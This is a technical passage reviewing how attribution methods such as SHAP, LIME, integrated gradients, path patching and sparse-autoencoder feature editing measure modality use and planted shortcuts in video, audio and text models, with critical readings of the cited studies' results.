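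The larger loss of accuracy from hiding the video has a similar explanation. A random guess is right 20% of the time with 5 options and 7% of the time with 15. Without the video, VideoLLaMA3 scored 44% with the original options and 28% with the longer list, or 24 and 21 points above chance. The model may therefore use the video just as before, while guessing from the text has become harder. That is still an improvement for someone designing a benchmark, but adding options didn't work everywhere. On LVBench, it never increased VideoLLaMA3's loss of accuracy from hiding the video.

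### Two models listening to music

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) applied MM-SHAP to two models that answer questions about recordings. The questions came from MuChoMusic, a benchmark of 1,187 four-option questions that Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024) built from written descriptions of music. Morais and Fuentes used the questions whose recordings came from the MusicCaps collection, about 71% of the total.

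They cut each recording into as many segments as there were text tokens and hid a segment by setting its waveform to zero. The value function was the sum of the logits of the tokens in the model's original answer. They ran each question both with and without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy, with example | Audio share | Accuracy, without example | Audio share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
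| Qwen-Audio | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| MU-LLaMA | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

SHAP attributes MU-LLaMA's answers evenly to audio and text, but the model's accuracy is only a little above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Morais and Fuentes conclude that balanced use of the inputs doesn't guarantee better performance. Audio's share of the attribution also didn't differ between questions the models answered correctly and those they got wrong.

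An even split between audio and text isn't evidence that MU-LLaMA uses the audio well, because the two inputs have the same number of features and pure noise would also produce a share of about 0.50. Morais and Fuentes found that MU-LLaMA's negative audio values were as large as its positive ones and that its strong values were spread across the whole recording, even when the answer depended on a single sound. Because the share is calculated from absolute values, all of these values count as audio use.

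A simpler test by Weck and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced each recording with white noise or a random track from the dataset. Qwen-Audio's accuracy fell significantly, but MU-LLaMA's didn't, even though MU-LLaMA had the larger audio share. The audio may well change MU-LLaMA's logits without helping it choose the right answer.

### The bell

Morais and Fuentes also looked at which parts of a recording received credit. Asked what sound effect could be heard in one piece, Qwen-Audio correctly chose the bell. For the word "bell" in its answer, the positive audio values were concentrated where the bell rings. The word "bell" in the options also received a lot of credit, as did a piano note elsewhere in the recording.

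An audio share of around 0.2 could mean that the model barely uses the recording, or that it picks out the one moment it needs and gets the rest from the text. The share alone can't show which. The bell example fits the second explanation, and Morais and Fuentes report the same pattern for Qwen-Audio on other questions about single sounds.

The evidence is thin, however, because few questions were suitable. The researchers started with correctly answered questions that had especially high or low audio shares, which gave them 35 after they removed duplicates and faulty items. Few of these depended on a single sound, so they searched the benchmark for phrases such as "at the beginning" and ended up with 13. Most music questions are about melody, instruments or structure, and it is hard to mark the relevant second for these.

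The question's wording also hints at the answer. It asks for a sound effect, and the options are "syncopated rhythms", "bell sound effect", "piano played by a solo musician" and "trumpet fanfare". Only one option contains the words "sound effect", so a model could choose it without the audio. The map suggests that the audio contributed to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model needed it. A bell is also a prominent sound, so silencing it changes the recording more than silencing a quiet passage would. Removing the bell, or adding one to a recording without one, would show whether the answer depends on it.

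### Weak wrong answers

The leak in the bell question comes from the design of MuChoMusic. Each question has three wrong answers: one that is relevant to the question but wrong for the recording, one that is true of the recording but doesn't answer the question, and one that is neither true nor relevant. A reader can usually reject the last two from the text alone, and guessing between the remaining two options gives 50% accuracy.

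Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, gave the questions to 11 language models that can't process audio. Eight scored over 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. Weck and colleagues had reported 51.4% for Qwen-Audio, the strongest audio model they tested. One question asked which instrument starts a piece, with the options synthesizer, "rueful tune", acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B rejected the rueful tune because it isn't an instrument, then correctly chose the guitar because many songs start with one.

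The scores aren't entirely comparable, because Zang and colleagues prompted the text-only models to guess and to think step by step, but took the audio models' scores from earlier papers because they couldn't reproduce those scores. Still, the text-only results show that a model can reach 50% on MuChoMusic without any audio. Qwen-Audio's higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it uses audio better than MU-LLaMA does, and the noise test is more informative.

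To fix the benchmark, Zang and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong ones. They had a language model write many candidates, then used a small text-only model to select the most tempting. They measured this with a perceptual index, which is the probability that the text-only model assigns to the wrong answers:

$$\text{PI} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}(\text{wrong options})}{p_{\text{text}}(\text{all options})}.$$

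The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861, meaning that the text-only model's average probability for the correct answer fell from 57% to 14%. Other text-only models then scored close to chance, and so did the audio models when given noise.

A text-only model that had no preference between four options would have an index of 0.75, so the new options make the text misleading rather than just removing the clues, at least for the model that selected them. That is reasonable for a test of listening, but the scores no longer represent performance on ordinary questions. The method also can't repair bad items, such as two whose correct answer is "Not specified in the description". In newer benchmarks such as *Music I Care About* (2026), models still beat chance with the music missing or replaced by noise, which the paper takes as a sign that its wrong options could be better.

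Removing the options altogether might also make models use the audio more. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe recordings freely, its audio share rose from 0.23 to 0.73 (the paper prints "0.73%", apparently a typo). This makes sense because a request for a description contains little information about the music.

But the increase may also come from how they counted features. They kept the number of audio segments the same as for the multiple-choice questions, while a request for a description is probably much shorter than a question with options and a worked example. If there were 120 segments and 12 words, for example, an audio share of 0.73 would mean an average of 0.0061 per segment and 0.0225 per word. The audio's PFC would then be 21%, compared with 23% in the multiple-choice test, where the numbers of features were equal. With these invented counts, the average segment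 would matter no more than before.

### Short segments, silence and black frames

Tying the number of segments to the number of tokens also determines each segment's length. A ten-second recording with 100 tokens gets segments of a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a click or the start of a note but not for a melody or a rhythm. When most of the recording is present, removing one segment changes very little because its neighbours carry the same information. Shapley values partly correct for this by also testing the segment when its neighbours are missing, but those tests use recordings with many gaps. Segment length also changes with the wording. Adding a worked example shortens the segments, so the audio shares with and without the example aren't directly comparable, as Morais and Fuentes acknowledge.

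Masking audio by setting the waveform to zero produces silence, which is itself part of music. If the question is whether a piece is interrupted, a masked segment could look like an interruption. Cutting abruptly to zero can also add a click that wasn't in the recording. Morais and Fuentes suggest using white noise or an average of the neighbouring segments instead, but noise is also a sound, and the average could restore some of what the mask was meant to hide.

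Blanked video frames cause the same difficulty. A video with half its frames black looks like flickering or damaged footage, and the effect of that on the model's output becomes part of every frame's value. The six models also didn't all get the same mask. FrozenBiLM receives features that another network has extracted from the frames, and setting those features to zero isn't the same as showing a black picture.

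Pollard and Wray found a clear example of such an artefact in the text. They blanked the words in the correct answer that had positive values, which should have made the models less likely to choose it. Instead, accuracy often rose slightly, and FrozenBiLM's rose by 14 points on EgoSchema. They think the damaged option stood out from the others. If so, blanks can act as a cue, and some of the credit given to answer words may reflect the pattern of blanks.

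### Accuracy as the value function

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, replace inputs with different ones instead of leaving them blank. Their benchmark uses 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or thunder, that a person can recognise equally well from a video, a sound or a written description. To answer a question, a model must recognise the subject and know a fact about it. The researchers replace any combination of the three inputs with material about other subjects, and every question includes an option to abstain.

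Their value function is accuracy over the whole set of questions, with some inputs intact and the others replaced. With three inputs there are only eight combinations, so they can calculate the Shapley values exactly. For Gemini 2.5 on the version with generated video and audio, the accuracies were:

| Inputs left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 60.0% |
| video | 83.5% |
| audio | 37.2% |
| text | 90.7% |
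| video and audio | 83.7% |
| video and text | 96.4% |
| audio and text | 92.8% |
| all three | 96.5% |

The Shapley value of the audio, in percentage points, is

$$\phi_A = \frac{37.2 - 60.0}{3} + \frac{83.7 - 83.5}{6} + \frac{92.8 - 90.7}{6} + \frac{96.5 - 96.4}{3} \approx -7.2.$$

The same calculation gives 17.8 for the video and 25.9 for the text. Text had the largest value in all ten models tested, and audio had a negative value in seven of them.

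When the values are based on accuracy, an input gets credit only if it changes whether answers are right, whereas a change in a logit counts even when the answer stays the same. An input that causes mistakes gets a negative value. MM-SHAP would count this as use because it takes absolute values, which here would turn the audio's −7.2 into a share of 14%. An input can also get a value near zero because the other inputs are enough to answer the question, which is likely in this benchmark because all three inputs originally identify the same subject. Because the researchers replace inputs instead of removing them, the values also depend on how easily the replacements mislead the model.

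The result for text is fairly strong, since people recognised the subjects from each input about equally often. But Al Nazi and colleagues concede that the descriptions may still be richer than the other inputs. The answer options also matter. When the researchers tested two models without them, accuracy with only the text intact was 0.8% to 4.3%, the lowest of the three single-input conditions.

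Al Nazi and colleagues conclude from the negative values that audio is actively harmful in most models. The calculation for Gemini doesn't support this. Nearly all of the −7.2 comes from the first term, which compares having only the audio intact with having no inputs intact. The correct response differs between these conditions. Human annotators nearly always judged that the model should abstain with nothing intact and answer with only the audio intact.

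Gemini abstained about 60% of the time when no input was intact, and its accuracy there was 60% because abstaining was the correct answer. If it ignored the audio, it would abstain just as often when only the audio was intact, but those abstentions would be wrong. Spreading its other answers evenly over the four remaining options would give an accuracy of about 10%. It scored 37.2%, so the audio helped it, even though the audio's Shapley value is negative.

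The same effect explains why only VideoLLaMA2, Phi-4 and Uni-MoE-2 got positive audio values. These three models also abstained least when no input was intact. The sign of the audio's value seems to depend more on how readily a model abstains than on how it uses the audio. Counting the original subject's answer as correct in all eight conditions and reporting abstention separately would remove this effect.

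## Planted words in text classifiers

Nobody knew the correct attribution for the video frames or the music segments, so a strange SHAP value could have come from the model, the masking or too few samples. Planted shortcuts, like the tags that Adebayo and colleagues added to X-rays, remove much of this uncertainty. The experimenters know one cue that a faithful explanation has to show, so they can score each method on whether it shows that cue. Text makes this easier because the cue can be a single token.

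The usual alternative to planting words is to compare a method's top-ranked words with the words that people mark as evidence. This comparison can give a good method a low score, because if a model ignores the evidence and relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will highlight the shortcut instead of the words people marked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, likewise argues that planting provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations alone can't supply.

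### A protocol for scoring explanations

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They had noticed that standard methods could contradict each other. When they explained one BERT model's classification of a film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence and another gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model had learned to associate certain names with good reviews wouldn't have known which method to trust.

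The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Add synthetic examples to a real dataset. Each one is a real text with the shortcut inserted and the label changed to match it. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. They should do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
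4. Check that the first model gets nearly everything right on the synthetic test set and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the tokens in every synthetic test text.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the shortcut tokens.

The fourth step establishes the ground truth. The second model's failure shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label, so the first model must have used the shortcut to succeed. In the experiments, models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the synthetic texts right, and models trained on the original data got 50% right.

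Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post about the work with the same title, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". The two nonsense words in that order make the label negative, while either one alone has no effect. The researchers also put single nonsense words into some of the ordinary training texts so that the model couldn't treat every text containing one as special.

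The main score is precision@k, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If $G(x)$ is the set of shortcut tokens in text $x$, and $\text{top}_k(x)$ is the set of tokens that a method ranks highest, then over a test set $D$

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}.$$

A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other scores 0.5. A second metric, the mean rank, measures how far down the ranking a person has to read, on average, to find every shortcut token.

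The researchers compared four families of methods on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time. Two of the families, LIME and integrated gradients, appeared earlier. The other two use the gradient directly. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, with one sensitivity for each number. "Gradient length" is the length of this list as a vector (its L2 norm). "Gradient × input" multiplies each sensitivity by the number it belongs to and adds up the products. These are the precision scores on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts:

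| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

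The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on both kinds of pair. Success on a single token also didn't guarantee success on pairs. On the LSTM, every method found the single token at least 95% of the time, but gradient length found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the list of sensitivities instead of taking its length lowered BERT's single-token score from 0.99 to about 0.4. A likely reason is that positive and negative sensitivities cancel when averaged. For example, the list $(3, -3)$ has an average of 0 but a length of about 4.2. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the table's neutral baseline of mask tokens with zeros lowered the single-token score from 0.71 to 0.29.

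Longer texts made the task harder. On full IMDB film reviews, which are about ten times as long, LIME scored 0.77 for BERT's token-in-context shortcut. The mean rank was 97, so LIME usually put one of the two tokens near the top and often ranked the other far down. An auditor who read only the top of the list would find half of the rule and might mistake it for the whole rule.

The text itself sometimes agrees with the planted label. In a positive review with a planted "positive" cue, the model might get the answer from either the review or the cue, like the constructed model A, so the cue isn't clearly the most important part. Bastings and colleagues tested whether this mattered by using synthetic texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

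All the scores come from one trained copy of each model, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The comparison also didn't include SHAP. LIME is the most similar method it included, but Kernel SHAP uses different weights, which could change the rankings. The advice to use gradient length on BERT applies to nonsense words that always predicted the label. Real shortcuts such as "nobody" have meanings of their own and usually predict the label less reliably.

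Models newer and larger than BERT and the LSTM still learn planted cues. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) trained models on SST-2 with capitalisation as the cue. When the cue matched the label in 99% of cases, a Llama model's accuracy on clean text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, about chance level, and a Gemma model's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

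### SHAP and the word "honestly"

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied SHAP to words planted in Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. They removed every "honestly" from the data, then put the word back at the start of a random sentence with a probability that rose with the rating: 0% for one star, 25% for two, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five. In a second test set, they reversed these probabilities.

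BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on the first test set and 36.4% on the reversed one. The two sets differed only in where "honestly" appeared, so the drop already shows that the model relied on the word.

The researchers then computed SHAP values for 100 reviews and averaged them separately for the shortcut tokens and all other tokens. "Honestly" averaged +1.58 for the five-star label and −0.85 for the one-star label, as expected from the planted pattern. The value function was presumably a logit, since a change in probability can't exceed 1. When the link between the word and the rating was weaker, the five-star average fell to 0.53.

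The other tokens averaged −0.007 for both labels, but this exaggerates the contrast because positive and negative values cancel out. If "delicious" scored +1 and "awful" scored −1, their average would be zero even though both matter a great deal. The near-zero average therefore doesn't show that individual words had little influence, or that "honestly" ranked above them.

The larger limitation is that Zhou and colleagues already knew which word to examine. They confirmed that SHAP gives the expected sign to a cue they had planted. To show that SHAP could lead an auditor to "honestly" without that knowledge, they would have needed a measure like precision@k, which counts how often the cue reaches the top of the SHAP ranking.

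Their results also allow a check on whether larger SHAP values mean greater reliance. In one version of the data, they used 15 synonyms such as "frankly speaking" instead of a single word. In another, they opened every review with a sentence about where the reviewer wrote it, naming a country more often for high ratings and a city more often for low ones. They ran SHAP on BERT and on AFR, which retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on examples that go against the shortcut. The table compares the average SHAP values for five stars with the fall in macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts all five ratings equally, between the normal and reversed test sets:

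| Cue | BERT: SHAP value | BERT: fall in F1 | AFR: SHAP value | AFR: fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 1.58 | 0.310 | 1.51 | 0.309 |
| Synonyms | 0.33 | 0.203 | 0.40 | 0.219 |
| Country names | 0.19 | 0.334 | 0.09 | 0.289 |

For each cue, the model with the larger SHAP value also had the larger fall, although three comparisons with such small gaps could easily come out that way by chance. The pattern does not hold across cues. In BERT, country names had the largest fall but the smallest SHAP values, about an eighth of those for "honestly". An auditor who ranked these three shortcuts by their average SHAP values would have put the most damaging one last. This may be partly because the credit spreads over several tokens, since a country's name can be long and the sentence around it was also planted.

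SHAP also can't credit a missing word, because it scores only the words that are in a review. In the planted data, a review without "honestly" can't have five stars, so the word's absence is itself a cue. Attribution on models' internal features has a related weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found that, in GPT-2, it located inserted sentiment well above chance (an AUC of 0.792) but barely located deletions (0.520).

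Zhou and colleagues also planted styles. When they linked high ratings to reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare and low ratings to reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway, BERT's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 33.3% on a test set with the styles reversed. They didn't run SHAP on these models. Bastings and colleagues limited their protocol to specific words because a style has no single token for a method to find.

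### Watching attributions during training

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, January 2026) proposed using attributions to catch a shortcut while the model is still learning it. Dhayalkar trained two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs, or passes through the training data. After each epoch, he ranked the tokens in the same 500 texts by their attribution scores. He measured how much the rankings had changed since the previous epoch as "explanation drift", which is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two epochs, averaged over the texts.

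The stabilisation point is the first epoch at which drift becomes low and stays low. If $D_t$ is the drift between epochs $t-1$ and $t$, it is the earliest $t$ for which

$$\frac{D_t + D_{t+1}}{2} \leq \text{median}(D_2, D_3, D_4, D_5).$$

It was epoch 3 in every run, for both models and both datasets, with and without a planted shortcut. The definition makes this result almost unavoidable, although Dhayalkar presents it as evidence that explanations stabilise early. If drift falls with every epoch, the median of the four values is the average of the middle two, $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. Epoch 2 fails the test because its average, $(D_2 + D_3)/2$, is larger than the median, and epoch 3 passes because its average equals the median. The result is therefore epoch 3 whether drift falls quickly or slowly.

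For the shortcut test, he added a token that matched the label to the start of 80% of the training texts and to none of the validation texts. He then measured the token's share of total absolute attribution on 200 training texts that contained it. The share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high. He takes this as a sign that attributions can reveal growing reliance on a shortcut that can't be seen from accuracy.

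The idea is sensible, but the choice of method weakens the evidence. Dhayalkar used gradient × input on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In the Bastings comparison, that method found a single planted token in BERT only 29% of the time on the same dataset. Accuracy also partly showed the problem. DistilBERT's best score on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, was 88.9% with ordinary training and 84.6% with the planted token. Since the experimenter knows the token, he could directly test the model's reliance on it after each epoch by attaching the wrong token to some texts and counting how many answers change.

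### Actor names in film reviews

All of these methods score the words in the input, so they can't show how the model gets from a word to a label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more natural cue and traced it through the model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put one actor's name (the "good" actor) in positive reviews and another's (the "bad" actor) in negative ones.

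The cue appeared in only 72 of 24,862 reviews, or about 0.3%. (Eshuijs and colleagues give the frequency as 0.03% in one place, apparently a slip.) By comparison, about one training text in six contained a deciding shortcut in the Bastings experiments, and Dhayalkar planted his in 80%. If the cue were equally rare in the test set, it could hardly affect an ordinary benchmark score, because getting all of those reviews right instead of all of them wrong would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

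To measure its effect, the researchers put the good or bad actor's name into test reviews and compared accuracy with that on the original text:

| Name in the review | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Good actor | 96.8% | 33.4% |
| Original name | 84.1% | 69.9% |
| Bad actor | 54.3% | 87.4% |

A bad actor's name lowered the model's score by 29.8 points on positive reviews, and a good actor's name lowered it by 36.5 points on negative ones, an average drop of about 33 points. Because the review's opinion of the film stayed the same, this direct counterfactual test establishes, before any internal analysis, that the model uses the names.

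### Tracing the name with path patching

Eshuijs and colleagues then used path patching to find the components through which the name affects the classifier's output. Path patching isolates the effect of one route through the model at a time, whereas ordinary activation patching can show that a component matters but not which route its effect took.

This is possible because the residual stream is a running sum. The input to any component $r$ is the token's starting representation $e$ plus the outputs $o_c$ of all the components before it:

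$$x_r = e + \sum_{c \text{ before } r} o_c.$$

Researchers run the model on two versions of a review, one with an ordinary name and one with the planted name, and save the outputs from both. They then repeat the first run but change a single term in the sum that reaches $r$. If the sender $s$ produced $o_s$ with the ordinary name and $o'_s$ with the planted one, $r$ now receives

$$x'_r = x_r - o_s + o'_s.$$

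Every other component still receives the original $o_s$, so any change in the logit difference between "positive" and "negative" must be caused by the path from $s$ through $r$ to the output.

Researchers usually search backwards from the output. They first look for the components that affect it directly, then for the components that feed those, and so on towards the input. In the actor-name model, this search identified early MLP layers and late attention heads. One of the important heads was 11.2, which is head 2 in layer 11, the last of GPT-2's twelve layers (counting from zero).

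MLP layers can't move information between positions, so the early ones probably add information at the name's own position that marks it as good or bad. The late heads focus on the name and carry that information to the position where the model gives its answer.

The researchers tested how much of the name's effect the circuit could produce by itself and got two figures, 57% and 69%. The remaining 31% to 43% must depend on other components or on interactions with them. The most important heads also differed between trained models, so the finding about head 11.2 applies to one set of weights. Even for those weights, another circuit might explain the behaviour equally well.

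Switching off the shortcut heads had a larger effect on accuracy than these percentages suggest. In this test, a misleading name lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and ablation cut that loss by four-fifths, to 6 points. Accuracy can recover by more than the logit difference does because the model's answer changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. Suppose a negative review has a positive-minus-negative logit difference of −1, and the good actor's name adds 3. The difference becomes +2, so the model wrongly answers "positive". If ablation removes 69% of the name's effect, the name adds only 0.93 and the difference becomes −0.07. The model then answers correctly, even though nearly a third of the name's effect remains.

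The ablation is the strongest mechanistic evidence in the study because it confirms a prediction about what happens when someone intervenes on the model. It is useful as a repair only if the model stays accurate on ordinary reviews. A head that responds to actors' names may also respond to words such as "dull", in which case switching it off would remove some task-relevant information along with the shortcut.

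### Head-based Token Attribution

The researchers turned their findings into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces what the heads contribute to the label back to individual tokens. It depends on the fact that a head's output is a sum with one term for each token it reads. At the position where the model answers, head $h$ gives token $j$ an attention weight $a_{hj}$, and these weights add up to 1. It multiplies the token's current representation $x_j$ by two learned matrices, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, and adds up the weighted results:

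$$o_h = \sum_j a_{hj}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j.$$

Let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits for "positive" and "negative". Leaving aside a rescaling step before the output, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$(u_+ - u_-)\cdot o_h = \sum_j a_{hj}\,(u_+ - u_-)\cdot W_O^h W_V^h x_j.$$

Each term on the right belongs to one token, so the token's score over a set of heads $H$ is

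$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{h \in H} a_{hj}\,(u_+ - u_-)\cdot W_O^h W_V^h x_j.$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to an actor's name, whose content would add 5 to the logit difference at full attention, and 40% to "dull", whose content would subtract 2. The name scores $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ and "dull" scores $0.4 \times (-2) = -0.8$, so the head shifts the logit difference by 2.2 towards "positive".

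HTA needs only one forward pass per review because the model computes every quantity in the formula during that pass. Eshuijs and colleagues report 3,000 passes for LIME in the main text and 1,000 in an appendix. If an auditor first has to find the relevant heads by path patching, that takes extra computation, but only once for each model. Unlike LIME, HTA also needs access to the model's internals.

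They compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on how well the scores distinguish the shortcut. HTA and LIME had similar AUCs, which here measure how often the shortcut outscores whatever it is compared with. HTA did better on Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores in units of their spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{shortcut}} - \text{mean}_{\text{other}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

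The AUC and $d$ can disagree because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Once the shortcut nearly always ranks higher, the AUC can't improve much, while $d$ keeps growing as the gap widens. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a $d$ of 3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.983 and a $d$ of 4 to an AUC of 0.998. A wider gap helps someone who wants to flag every score above a threshold. It matters less to someone who only reads the top of a ranking, for whom HTA and LIME were about equally good.

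The comparison didn't include SHAP, so it can't show whether HTA is better than SHAP at finding shortcuts. The result for integrated gradients may also depend on its settings, because the choice of baseline mattered a lot on BERT.

### Does the model decide too early?

Eshuijs and colleagues interpret the circuit as a premature decision, in which the heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2's design gives this some support, because each token's representation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the actor's name is the tenth word of a 200-word review, its representation is the same whatever the next 190 words are. Any label that a head copies from that position therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the review.

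Although the name's contribution is ready early, the accuracy figures show that the rest of the review still affects the model's decision. With the good actor's name, the model labeled 97% of positive reviews and 67% of negative reviews as positive. With the bad actor's name, those figures fell to 54% and 13%. Changing the name therefore moved the share labeled positive by 42 to 54 points, while changing the review's actual opinion moved it by 30 to 42 points. The name seems to have a strong influence that the rest of the review can outweigh.

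The location of the heads supports the same conclusion. Head 11.2 is in the last layer, and how strongly it attends to the name depends partly on the position where the model answers. By then, eleven layers have been able to bring information from the whole text to that position. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) used activation patching to study sentiment in GPT-2 and found that the model integrates context such as negation and sarcasm mainly in layers 8 to 11. If the same is true of the actor-name model, it processes the name at about the same depth as it integrates context. This evidence is indirect, because Hatua didn't test the actor-name model.

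A more direct test would keep the text up to and including the name, rewrite only what follows, and measure how much head 11.2 adds to the logit difference. If that contribution stayed the same regardless of the new text, the result would support the idea that this head bypasses context. If it shrank when the new text was strongly negative, the head would be using the context.

Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that a final token may score highly only because it has collected context from earlier tokens. HTA credits the position a head reads from, which by the last layer can hold much more than the word that started there. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found signs that models collect sentiment at commas, periods and certain nouns, and that these tokens can matter as much as the phrases they summarise. Experiments in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language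 Models* (2025) suggest that in GPT-2, information from a prompt's first sentence moves to its first period within the first four layers.

A high HTA score on a period therefore probably doesn't mean that the model has learned a rule about periods. The same caution applies to names. In "a tedious performance by" followed by an actor's name, the name could pick up information from "tedious", so a head that read the name would be passing on a legitimate opinion. This can't fully explain the result for the planted actors, because swapping their names while keeping the surrounding words the same still lowered accuracy by 33 points. For a highlighted word that nobody planted, the auditor would need to make the same swap to find out whether the model was using the word or the text before it.

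## Gender in an occupation classifier, and SHAP on internal features

Gender in a biography is harder to edit than an actor's name in a film review, because first names, pronouns and words such as "née" all convey it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for gender inside the model instead of editing the text. They trained a classifier on biographies in which gender and occupation were perfectly correlated, identified the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features it relied on, and deleted those that seemed irrelevant to occupation.

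The biographies came from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Only the probe was trained.

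On the balanced test set, the classifier named the right occupation 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time (counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female). These two figures show how it handled conflicts. Let $a$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 0.619, \qquad \frac{a+(1-b)}{2} = 0.874,$$

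which gives $a = 0.993$ and $b = 0.245$. When gender and occupation pointed to different answers, the classifier followed gender about three times in four. The balanced data therefore establish the shortcut before anyone looks inside the model.

### Ranking and judging the features

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They then estimated how much each feature mattered to the classifier. Let $m$ be the classifier's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct training label. The indirect effect of a feature with activation $f$ is the change in loss when someone sets the feature to zero:

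$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x).$$

A separate run for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect with integrated gradients, applied to the feature's activation instead of to words, with zero as the baseline:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (0 - f) \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}.$$

If a feature has an activation of 2 and an average sensitivity of −0.3, deleting it is estimated to raise the loss by about 0.6. In a separate test on grammar, Marks and colleagues found that such estimates generally agreed well with the effects of actually changing the features.

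They added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged over biographies and kept the features with the largest effects. This left 67 for a person to judge. For each one, they looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most strongly and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they deleted it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they deleted it. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and deleted them. They call the procedure SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming.

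SHIFT depends on people understanding the features. Machine learning researchers rated the most influential SAE features in this classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential individual neurons. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they couldn't tell which ones to delete.

### Accuracy after the deletion

These are the results on the balanced test set, in percent. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

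| Method | Occupation | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

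The concept bottleneck gives the classifier only the similarities between a biography's activations and those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The methods in the two rows marked "chosen with gender labels" use the balanced data to find the neurons or features that contribute most to predicting gender. SHIFT does not use that data but still predicts occupation as well as the second of these methods, so the human judgments were good.

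Calculated the same way as before, accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from about 25% to 85% with SHIFT, while accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99% to 93%. The drop isn't necessarily damage, because a classifier that ignores gender loses an easy clue to the occupations of those two groups. The classifier trained on balanced data also gets about 92% on them.

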